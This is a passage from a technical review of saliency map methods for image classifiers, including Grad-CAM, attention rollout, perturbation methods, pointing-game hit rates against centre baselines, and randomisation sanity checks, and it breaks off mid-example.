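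*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes another version of the rule, which shares out positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 ignores all negative contributions.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

The methods so far trace the score back to individual pixels. Class activation mapping stops at the last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns. This layer outputs a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each showing where one learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel, appears in the image.

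Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied this to networks that add up each feature map over all its cells and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of the totals. If f_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k in one cell, and w_k is its weight for the chosen class, the map is

M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

The values of M across all cells sum to the class score, apart from any constant term, so the peak is the cell that contributes most to the score. Computing the map takes only a forward pass. However, many networks of the time had a different final stage. Zhou and colleagues had to replace that stage and retrain the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

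Grad-CAM removes this requirement by using gradients as the weights. Selvaraju and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Run a forward pass and save the feature maps A_k of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run a backward pass from the class score, but only as far as that layer.
3. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of each feature map to get its weight, α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A_k(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero, L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k).

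The last step removes cells that count against the class, which often belong to another object. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and the chosen class is "cat". Map 1 responds to fur and map 2 to feathers.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 (fur) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
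| Derivatives for map 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Map 2 (feathers) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Derivatives for map 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The average derivative is 0.5 for fur and −0.25 for feathers. The saliency map peaks in the top right, where the fur response is strongest, but more fur there would hardly raise the score because the derivative in that cell is only 0.2. Most of the fur map's weight comes from the bottom left, and averaging applies that weight to every cell in the grid.

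HiResCAM, a later method, skips the averaging and multiplies every value by its own derivative. Here it gives −0.5, 0.8, 4.2 and −0.3, and the peak moves to the bottom left. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that when a network averages its last feature maps directly before the final stage, as ResNet does, the derivative is the same in every cell of a feature map. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same map at that layer. If the final stage is a single weighted sum, Grad-CAM also matches class activation mapping, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. In other networks, Grad-CAM only approximates each cell's contribution.

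A high Grad-CAM weight also doesn't guarantee that a feature map's region raises the score much. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) give an example of three feature maps with weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they kept only the part of the image that each map highlighted, the map with the highest weight raised the score least. Score-CAM therefore sets its weights with this test. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask, and measures how far the masked image's score exceeds that of a baseline image. This takes a forward pass for every feature map, and a large network can have hundreds or thousands of them. In tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, Score-CAM was about eight times slower than the gradient-based methods.

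### Attention maps for vision transformers

A vision transformer uses tokens instead of convolutional feature maps of this kind. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Many models add a class token and compute the final prediction from it. In every layer, each token takes in information from all the tokens, in proportions set by its attention weights, which add up to 1.

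The most direct map shows the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer. But by then the tokens have already exchanged information, so a token may mostly carry content from other patches. Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), accounts for this by multiplying the attention of all L layers:

Rollout = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁, where Ã = ½(A + I)

A is a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over its parallel attention heads. The identity matrix I represents the part of each token that skips attention unchanged. The map is the class token's row of the result.

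Suppose a transformer has two layers and two patches, and the class token's attention in the second layer is 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to patch 1 and 0.2 to patch 2. Patch 1 looks three times as important as patch 2. In the first layer, patch 1 gave 80% of its attention to patch 2 and 20% to itself, patch 2 attended only to itself, and the class token divided its attention equally between the patches. Rollout gives 0.33 to patch 1 and 0.37 to patch 2, so the peak moves to patch 2.

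Both maps need only a forward pass, but neither uses the class score, so each map is the same for "dog" and "ball". This makes them closer to image-only maps than to attribution maps. Attention also measures how much information a token takes, not how that information affects the score. The map peaks at the patch that the class token draws on most, which can be evidence against the labelled class.

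Relevance propagation can make the map specific to a class again, but the usual rules need to be changed. *Playing the Network Backward* explains that the attention weights and the rescaling of tokens between layers both depend on the image, so the relevance no longer adds up to the score. One solution treats both as fixed and passes relevance only through the content that the tokens exchange. The resulting map shows which patches supplied the evidence, given where the network attended, but not why it attended there. Another solution, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

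### Perturbation methods

It is also possible to test removal directly, by hiding part of the image and running the classifier again. These methods don't need access to the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records the drop in the score at each position P:

D(P) = S(x) − S(x with P covered)

The peak is the square whose removal lowers the score most. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in 16-pixel steps takes 169 forward passes (13 by 13 positions), plus one for the original image. Ancona and colleagues show that the square's size changes the result. In their example, only larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject. One reason size can matter is that an image may contain the same evidence twice. If the score is max(a, b), where a and b are pixels that both have a value of 1, covering only one of them changes nothing,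 but covering both lowers the score to zero.

*RISE* (2018) introduced a method that hides many parts at once. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the steps. The method makes a coarse grid, switches off each cell at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts it by a small random amount. It multiplies the image by many such masks and records the score each time. If M_i is the mask's value at pixel i, the pixel's value is

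R_i = E[S(x ⊙ M) × M_i] / E[M_i]

where E is the average over masks and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the masks only switched pixels fully on or off, this would be the average score when pixel i is visible. For the three-pixel model, keeping each pixel half the time gives 3.75, 4.25 and 4.25. These are not shares of the score, as even a pixel with no effect would get 3, the average over all masks. The peak is the pixel whose presence goes with the highest average score. The cost is one forward pass per mask, and a stable map can take thousands.

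LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, hides irregular regions instead of squares. It divides the image into patches of similar colour, or superpixels, and greys out random combinations of them. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images. As *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains, LIME then fits a weighted linear model to the results. It chooses the values w to minimise

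Σ_z π(z) × [S(z) − w₀ − Σ_k w_k z_k]²

where z_k is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is grey, and π(z) gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The value w_k estimates how much the score falls, on average, when LIME hides superpixel k. All the pixels in a superpixel share its value, so the peak is a whole region, and a training method needs another rule to pick a point inside it.

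KernelSHAP fits the same linear model but sets the weights so that the values w_k estimate Shapley values. With m regions, of which s are visible, the weight is

π(z) = (m − 1) / [C(m, s) × s × (m − s)]

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of m. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when we add it to the image, taken over every order in which we could add the regions. In the three-pixel model, adding a raises the score by 1 if b is still missing and by 2 if b is already there, so its Shapley value is 1.5. In the same way, b gets the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5, and c always adds 2.5. The total is 6.5, so these are contributions, as in Integrated Gradients, but now b and c tie for the peak.

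The number of combinations doubles with every added region, so 50 superpixels have about 10¹⁵. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Working with single pixels would be much harder.

### How finely a map can locate anything

A map can have a value for every pixel and still contain much less detail. From a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last layer of ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. To display a Grad-CAM map, programs enlarge this grid to the size of the image and interpolate smoothly between cells. According to Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, the highest point of the enlarged map is always at the centre of a cell, which means that only 49 of the image's 50,176 pixels can be the peak.

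This limits accuracy for small objects. The cell centres are 16, 48, 80 pixels and so on from the left edge. A bird that stretches from pixel 18 to pixel 46 lies between two columns of centres, so the peak can't fall on it, even if the map gives the right cell the highest value. An upright rectangular object at least 32 pixels wide and high always contains a centre. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend a wider margin of two cells in each direction (64 by 64 pixels, or about 8% of the image), partly because each cell in the last layer merges four cells from the layer before.

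Finer grids can improve localization. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which refined its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. Its localization error, the share of images for which it failed to give both the right class and an accurate box, fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, although its classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. The researchers believe the coarse grid had limited the original network. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at separating classes as they moved from deep layers to earlier ones.

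A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches also has a 14-by-14 grid on a 224-pixel image. In perturbation methods, the size of the hidden regions limits the map's resolution. Even if a 32-pixel occlusion square moves one pixel at a time, the map can't show which part of the square mattered.

Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation give every pixel a separate value, but their peaks are not necessarily more precise. Smilkov and colleagues note that a few pixels in a gradient map have much higher values than the rest, so the peak may be one isolated pixel. For display, Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, which leaves about 500 pixels tied for the highest value in a 224 by 224 map. These pixels may be scattered across the image.

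## How often the saliency peak falls on the labelled object

Simonyan and colleagues were the first to use gradient maps to locate objects, in their entry to the 2013 ImageNet challenge. In the localisation task, a program named up to five classes for each photograph and drew a box for each one. An answer was correct if at least one of these guesses had the right class and a box that overlapped the true box well enough.

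The classifier in this entry was never trained on boxes. A colour-based segmentation program used the gradient map to mark the object, and each box was the tightest rectangle around the largest connected region it marked. The entry's error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the challenge winner and 50.0% for the group's entry from the year before, both of which were trained on boxes.

These errors include both wrong classes and poor boxes. The classifier's top five guesses missed the right class on 17.7% of the challenge's validation images. If the test images were about as hard, the other 29 points came from poor boxes. Even when the box is poor, the map's peak can still fall on the object. For example, if the map peaks on a dog's face and the segmentation stops at the collar, the box fails, but a patch cut around the peak still contains part of the dog.

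### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which tests only the peak. The method receives the correct class and produces a map. If the saliency peak lies on any annotated object of that class, the result is a hit, and otherwise it is a miss:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

They computed this score for each class and averaged the results. The score does not depend on whether the classifier would have predicted the class on its own, which suits training methods because the label is known in advance. It also does not measure how much of the object the map covers.

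Maps with a higher hit rate can produce less accurate boxes. In one version of their method, Zhang and colleagues subtracted, for example, a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", to remove what the two had in common. With the GoogLeNet classifier on Pascal VOC photographs, this raised the hit rate from 79.3% to 85.1%. When they drew boxes from both kinds of map on ImageNet, the subtraction raised the error from 38.7% to 57.0%, because it usually left only the most distinctive part of the object.

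The energy version of the game uses the whole map instead of the peak:

energy score = (sum of the scores on the object) / (sum of all the scores)

The energy score is the share of a map's total score that falls on the labelled object. It equals the chance of hitting the object with a pixel drawn at random in proportion to its score. Suppose a map gives 10 to one pixel on a dog, 1 to each of 90 other dog pixels, and 1 to each of 300 background pixels. The peak is a hit, but the energy score is 100/400, or 25%. The hit rate is the better guide for a training method that cuts its patch around the peak, and the energy score is the better guide for one that draws the patch's position at random from the map.

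### What counts as a hit

The type of annotation matters because a box also contains background. A pen lying diagonally across a photograph may fill a few per cent of its box, so a peak on the table beside it counts as a hit with boxes and a miss with masks. Zhang and colleagues used boxes for Pascal VOC and masks for COCO. They extended both kinds of target by 15 pixels on every side to be fair to methods with very coarse maps. This margin helps most with small objects. It turns a square object 20 pixels wide into a target about 50 pixels wide, with six times the area, but increases the area of one 200 pixels wide by only about a third.

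LIME and KernelSHAP give every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so a thousand pixels can tie for the peak. A common rule counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. If a tenth of the top superpixel covers the labelled dog and the rest covers a sofa, the rule counts a hit, but a patch centred on a random pixel of that superpixel would be centred on the sofa 90% of the time. The rule also counts a hit for any map that is zero everywhere, because all its pixels tie.

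Maps with a separate value for each pixel have the opposite problem, because one noisy pixel can determine the result. Zhang and colleagues blurred their gradient maps slightly before taking the peak, which raised the scores a little.

### Hit rates on ImageNet

*Playing the Network Backward* ran the pointing game on 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, using pixel masks from ImageNet-S. The tests used the central 224 by 224 pixels of each resized photograph and left out any photograph whose object lay entirely outside that area. The researchers generally chose each method's adjustable settings on 50 other photographs with masks, one per class. If several pixels tied for the peak, they counted a hit when any of them lay on the object. They ignored the signs of the scores, so strong evidence against the class could also form the peak.

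The table gives the hit rates in per cent for two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). LRP-γ is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives positive weights extra influence. The last column comes from a separate test on Pascal VOC.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.8 | 55.6 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
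| Integrated Gradients | 77.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 | 38.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.2 | 78.9 | 70.6 | 55.7 |
| LRP-γ | 69.2 | 84.2 | 87.3 | 59.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 83.0 | 87.3 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 56.5 | 47.1 |
| LIME | 97.2 | 92.6 | 89.7 | 78.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 95.4 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 79.3 |

With 565 photographs, most of the ImageNet hit rates are uncertain by two to four percentage points in either direction, but the differences between networks are much larger. The plain gradient's peak falls on the object in about three quarters of the photographs on VGG-16 but in barely more than a third on ViT-B/16. LRP-γ goes from the lowest rate in the table on VGG-16 to one of the highest on ViT-B/16. The hit rate therefore depends on both the saliency method and the network, so anyone designing a training method can't assume that it will carry over to a new classifier.

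The gradient map's peak is a poor guide to the object's location on ViT-B/16. The map's energy score is 41.1%, so a pixel drawn at random in proportion to the saliency scores would hit the object at least as often as the highest-scoring pixel does.

KernelSHAP and LIME lead the table partly because many pixels tie for the highest value in their maps. On ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP's top region typically contains 1,031 pixels, or about 2% of the picture. To correct for this, the study drew one of the tied pixels at random. Separately, it averaged every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels before finding the peak, so that all methods had the same resolution.

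| Network and method | Any tied pixel | One random tied pixel | 16-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, gradient | 36.1 | 36.1 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad | 70.6 | 70.6 | 83.5 |
| ViT-B/16, LRP-γ | 87.3 | 87.3 | 96.8 |
| ViT-B/16, attention rollout | 56.5 | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| ViT-B/16, LIME | 89.7 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP | 96.1 | 83.3 | 90.3 |
| ResNet-50, gradient | 55.6 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
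| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 87.3 | 86.2 | 95.9 |
| ResNet-50, KernelSHAP | 96.5 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| VGG-16, LRP-γ | 69.2 | 69.2 | 90.8 |

The single-pixel column is the most relevant to a method that centres a patch on the peak. Its best rates are 83.2% on VGG-16 (from LRP-ε, another version of relevance propagation), 86.2% on ResNet-50 and 87.3% on ViT-B/16, so even the best map for each network misses the object in about one photograph in six to eight. KernelSHAP falls behind LRP-γ on ViT-B/16 and is much slower. At the reported speeds on one A100 processor, LRP-γ would process ImageNet's training set in a little over a day, and KernelSHAP in about 100 days.

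The grid column overstates accuracy because it still seems to count a cell as a hit when any part of it touches the object. Attention rollout, whose maps are already constant over such cells, gets the same 56.5% as in the first column, and drawing one pixel from the cell lowers its score by about five points. This way of counting probably doesn't explain all of LRP-γ's rise on VGG-16, from 69.2% to 90.8%. Much of that rise must come from averaging away isolated bright pixels, which a training method can also do before it takes the peak. The gradient on ViT-B/16 hardly improves, so isolated pixels are not its main problem.

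A patch contains more than its central pixel, so it also helps to know what share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels lies on the object. This share was 85.0% for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and 81.6% for LRP-γ on ViT-B/16, but 38.6% for the gradient on ViT-B/16. These pixels don't have to be next to each other, so this is not quite the share of a patch that the object covers.

Pascal VOC was harder for almost every method. The test used 2,743 photograph-class pairs, again with pixel masks. The classifier could output only ImageNet's classes, so the researchers matched each Pascal class to its nearest ImageNet equivalent, such as "sorrel" for any horse. They tuned the older methods again on Pascal photographs, but LRP-γ still fell by 28 points and KernelSHAP by 17. The gradient stayed at 36.0%, perhaps because its score was already so low. Scores in this test were not corrected for ties, so KernelSHAP's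 79.3% is probably too high.

None of these tables includes an image-blind control, so we don't know how often a dot in the middle of the same photographs would have hit the object. This matters because ImageNet's objects tend to be in the middle.

### The centre baseline and weakly supervised localisation

When Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, they included a baseline that always picks the centre of the image. On Pascal VOC, this baseline hit the object 69.5% of the time, while the gradient's hit rate ranged from 76.0% to 79.3% across three networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on one of these networks, slightly below the baseline. On COCO, where objects are smaller and more scattered, the baseline scored 27.7% and the gradient 37.1% to 42.6%. A hit rate near 40% on COCO can therefore be a larger gain over the baseline than one in the high seventies on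 VOC, where the gain is less than ten points.

For ImageNet, the best evidence about the centre comes from weakly supervised localisation, which means drawing a box around an object after training only on image labels. The standard method keeps the pixels of a class activation map that are above some threshold, then draws the tightest box around the largest connected region. The map tends to cover only the most distinctive part of the object, so several later methods hid parts of the image or of the network's feature maps during training to make the classifier use the rest of the object. Their reported accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a collection of bird photographs. An image counted as correct only if it had both the right class and a good box.

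Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that most of this progress disappeared in a fair comparison. They retested class activation mapping and five later methods, including CutMix, on three networks and three datasets. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, chose among them using the same annotated images for every method, and used each method's best threshold. On ImageNet, they gave each method the correct class and measured the share of images in which its box had an intersection-over-union of at least 50% with a true box.

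Class activation mapping scored 63.5% on average, and the best of the five later methods, CutMix, scored 0.3 points higher. Earlier comparisons often used one fixed threshold for every method, which favoured methods with more spread-out maps. Some groups also chose their settings using results on the test images.

The centre baseline was a round blob in the middle of the image, whatever the photograph showed, evaluated at its own best threshold. It scored 52.5%, eleven points below class activation mapping. On the bird photographs, two thirds of the random settings did worse than the blob.

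The 52.5% also implies a minimum hit rate for the centre pixel. The baseline always draws a box centred on the image. Let its area be b, the area of the true box o, and the area they share s. An intersection-over-union of at least 50% means that

s ≥ ½(b + o − s)

Since o can't be smaller than s, s ≥ b/2, which means the true box covers at least half of the centred box and must reach the centre. The centre pixel lies in a labelled object's box in at least 52.5% of these images. A random pixel would do so about 36% of the time if the object fills the average share of an ImageNet picture. The rate for masks could be lower, because a box can contain the centre when the object doesn't.

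Choe and colleagues also tested whether annotated images are more useful for training a localiser than for tuning these methods. The tuning used 10 annotated images per ImageNet class, or 10,000 in all. A simple localiser trained on the same images scored 66.3%, more than any of the six methods averaged across the networks. For the birds, it scored 92.0% with five images per class, compared with 68.8% for class activation mapping. The same question applies on a smaller scale to the tuned hit rates in *Playing the Network Backward*, because the 50 masks used for tuning are also location labels. Someone with no masks might choose worse settings.

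Later researchers scored the maps differently. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Localization Map*, drew pixel masks for ImageNet's validation images and found that the ranking of methods depended on the type of annotation. Of five methods, CutMix came third when scored on boxes, ahead of class activation mapping, but last when scored on masks. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports a measure recommended by Choe and colleagues, which averages box accuracy over three overlap thresholds (30%, 50% and 70%). The average depends less on one arbitrary cut-off, but it still doesn't measure whether the peak falls on the object.

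### Attribution maps against simple controls

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested attribution maps against controls. They had trained a detector to recognise AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews, and wanted to know whether a map could justify the detector's decisions. For the pointing game, they used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had inserted an object or repainted a region. A hit meant the map's peak fell in the region the tool had been asked to change.

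| Map | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Edge map of the image | 65.0 |
| Occlusion | 60.5 |
| Blob at the centre | 56.0 |
| Raw attention | 47.5 |
| Attention rollout | 42.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 30.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17.0 |
| Layer-CAM | 8.0 |
| Random noise | 7.5 |

The edge map scored higher than every attribution method that gave a usable result on all the photographs. RISE scored 80.0%, but that is only four hits out of five, because just five of its 200 maps contained any positive score.

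The random noise map's peak fell in the edited region surprisingly rarely. On average, 16.8% of the map's total score lay in that region. Noise spreads its score evenly, so the edited regions must have filled about 17% of the picture, and a random pixel should land in them about 17% of the time. The noise map's rate may be lower because the noise peaked in the same place in every photograph. Against a 17% baseline, Integrated Gradients did no better than chance and Layer-CAM did worse.

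This experiment differs from the ImageNet tests in ways that make attribution maps look worse. The target was an edited region rather than a labelled object, and the traces an AI tool leaves may extend beyond it. For the 183 edits made by one tool in the full set of 368, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region the tool was supposed to change. The detector also recognised only 75 of the 200 photographs as fake, so the maps for the other 125 were computed for a "fake" verdict it hadn't reached. The study therefore doesn't show that an edge map would beat Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but it does show that a score of 60.5% can be misleading unless it is compared with the score for the centre of the picture.

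The comparison also depended on the size of the edit. The researchers combined three of their own maps and measured how well the result separated edited pixels from the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined map scored higher than the centre blob on the 58 smallest edits (0.336 against 0.290) but lower on the eight largest (0.743 against 0.925). A very large edit almost has to cover the centre, so the blob is almost certain to score well on it.

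In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested saliency maps of video classifiers by checking whether the highest-scoring frame fell within the annotated step of a procedure, such as opening a bottle. Choosing a frame at random succeeded in 44% to 52% of clips, depending on the size of the classifier, while Layer-CAM succeeded in 18% to 37%. Only the paper's own method beat the random choice at all three sizes. Another control, choosing the middle of the clip, succeeded in only 7.3% of cases. These rates don't apply to photographs, because the test concerns position in time, but they show that a control's strength has to be measured afresh on each collection.

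### Hitting the object without explaining the classifier

The edge map can't show what the detector relied on, because it is computed without the detector. Kuturin and colleagues checked this by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the detector's score fell. For 12 of the 17 maps they compared with random noise, the score fell more than it did for the noise. The edge map and the centre blob were not among those 12, despite their high hit rates.

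*Playing the Network Backward* found a similar split among methods that use the classifier. It removed the highest-scoring pixels first and averaged the class score over the first fifth of the removals. A lower average means the map gave its highest scores to pixels the classifier relied on. On ResNet-50, the average was 5.91 for the gradient and 6.15 for Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM hit the object far more often. LRP-γ did well on both tests, with an average of 4.53 and a hit rate of 84.2%.

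These results limit how well a hit rate can measure faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the classifier's output depends on. They matter less for choosing patches, because a training method that needs to keep a dog in the frame can use any map that finds the dog, even if it does so only because dogs have sharp edges or photographers centre them. These patterns may not hold in another collection. For example, the hit rate from always picking the image centre falls from 69.5% on Pascal VOC to 27.7% on COCO.

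### What is known about image-only maps

None of these studies measures how often an image-only saliency peak falls on the labelled object in ImageNet. This is a serious gap for methods such as SaliencyMix, which choose patches with image-only maps. The high rates for Grad-CAM and LRP-γ can't be used as estimates for image-only maps, because those methods use a trained classifier and the correct class.

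The closest figures come from easier or different tasks. Elazary and Itti found that the saliency peak fell on an outlined object in 43% of LabelMe images, against 21% by chance, but any outlined object counted as a hit. Kuturin and colleagues' edge map scored 65.0%, also using only the image, but its targets were edited regions, and pasting an object into a photograph adds edges. ImageNet could be easier than LabelMe because its objects are larger and more central, or harder because only one class counts. The ImageNet-S masks would make the ImageNet rate straightforward to measure, with a centre dot as a control.

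### From a hit rate to a gain

The simplest baseline is a random pixel. If the object fills a fraction p of the picture and the map's hit rate is h, the gain is h − p. The largest possible gain is 1 − p, so the map achieves this share of it:

(h − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose a map hits 70% of small objects, which each fill 5% of the picture, and 70% of large ones, which each fill 60%.

| | Small objects | Large objects |
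|---|---|---|
| Random pixel | 5% | 60% |
| Map | 70% | 70% |
| Gain | 65 points | 10 points |
| Share of the possible gain | 68% | 25% |

The hit rates are the same, but the map adds a lot of information about the small objects and little about the large ones.

An average over a whole collection can hide this. In a collection with equal numbers of these small and large objects, one map might hit 40% of the small ones and 90% of the large ones, while another hits 60% and 70%. Both average 65%, which is 32.5 points better than a random pixel. The second map is probably more useful for choosing patches, because random patches miss small objects completely more often than large ones.

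The same formula can be applied to the ImageNet results. If the objects in the 565 photographs filled 35.8% of the picture, like the average ImageNet object, then Grad-CAM's single-pixel rate of 86.2% on ResNet-50 would be a gain of 50 points, or 79% of the possible gain. The gradient's 36.1% on ViT-B/16 would be almost no gain. Both estimates are rough because the 35.8% comes from boxes, which are larger than masks, while cropping to the centre usually increases the object's share.

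Zhang and colleagues' results show how much object size matters. They also scored a harder subset, in which objects of the chosen class covered less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class was present. On Pascal VOC, the gradient's hit rate fell from 76.0–79.3% to 56.8–61.4%, but the centre's fell further, from 69.5% to 42.6%. The gradient's lead over the centre roughly doubled, from 7–10 points on all the photographs to 14–19 points on the harder ones. On COCO, where most objects were already hard to hit, the lead changed little, from 9–15 points overall to 11–17 on the harder subset.

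## Why a saliency peak misses the object

In the ImageNet tests, even the best map for each network missed the object in about one photograph in six to eight. Some misses come from the way a method computes its map. A better saliency method can't prevent every miss, because others happen when the classifier relies on something besides the object, or when the photograph shows several things and only one is labelled.

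### Maps that depend more on the image than on the classifier

An attribution map should depend on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from output to input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its map should look different.

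Giving the classifier's layers random weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same however many layers were randomized. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and ranking the pixels by the size of their scores gave an order similar to the original map's. But the signs of the scores became random, and with signs included, the rank correlation with the original map (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A training method that drops the signs before looking for the peak therefore keeps the part of the map that depends least on the classifier.

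In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the labels no longer had anything to do with its shape.

This is partly because several methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, which gives zero for every black pixel. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the peak therefore has to fall on the digit. Even a map from a network with random weights would get a perfect hit rate on such pictures, though it contains no information from training.

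Convolutional networks are also biased towards edges before any training. For example, an untrained network could apply a single filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, then set negative results to zero and add up the rest. Its input is a row of pixels that steps from white to black, and a unit with an input of zero counts as active, the convention Adebayo and colleagues use. In the flat parts of the row, all the units are active and their effects on any one pixel cancel, so the gradient is zero. Around the step, two units switch off, so the effects no longer cancel. The gradient is 1 or −1 at the two pixels on each side of the step and zero everywhere else, which makes the untrained network's gradient map an edge map.

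Relevance propagation can have the same weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows relevance maps that still contain the shape of a bird after randomizing the weights in several blocks of a VGG network. A modified version of the method removed much of that shape.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using such tests to rank saliency methods. One problem is that noise does well. A common measure of how similar two maps are, structural similarity, contains the factor

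(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small area, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the method seems highly sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps resemble noise, so they may pass for this reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may even add noise to the gradients by making the network's output less smooth. The objection also applies to *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a transformer built to score its own image patches. The paper treats the low similarity of its maps after randomisation as evidence that they show what the model uses, but noisy maps would give a low similarity too.

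Randomising the weights near the output also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use the lake, and a correct map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong signals tend to stay strong as well. Suppose each of ten outputs from the last trained layer is at least 10 times as large as any of ten others. If the next layer's weights are random with a mean of zero, the weaker ten will outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger ten at most about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, randomising one late layer left the class scores closely related to the originals and barely changed the relevance map.

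Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by blurring the 30 regions with the highest scores in each map and measuring how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should change a map, but recommend the test only as a pass-or-fail check.

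*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the test and avoided part of this criticism by randomising the whole of ViT-B/16. A map that reproduces the αβ version of relevance propagation still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map, the highest of any method tested. Since the lower layers were random too, this similarity must come from the image and the network's architecture. The routes that relevance takes through the network changed almost completely, and the similarity appears only when the method adds up all the routes into pixel scores.

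A map that depends little on the classifier can still find the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final classifying layers of a network that recognises brain tumours. Grad-CAM's maps then had a rank correlation of 0.330 with the originals, while those of Layer-CAM, a related method, had one of 0.920. Yet Layer-CAM's peak fell on the tumour in 30.7% of scans, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM, which uses the feature maps without gradients, had a correlation of 1.000 because its formula doesn't involve the final layers. Its peak fell on the tumour in 12.2% of scans.

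A map that fails a randomisation test may therefore still work as a location prior, but it has the weaknesses of image-only saliency.

### Gradients that jump and level off

A gradient map can peak in the wrong place because a tiny change in the image switches some of the network's units on or off. Suppose a classifier's score depends on two pixels:

S = 2 × max(0, a − 0.5) + max(0, b − 0.3)

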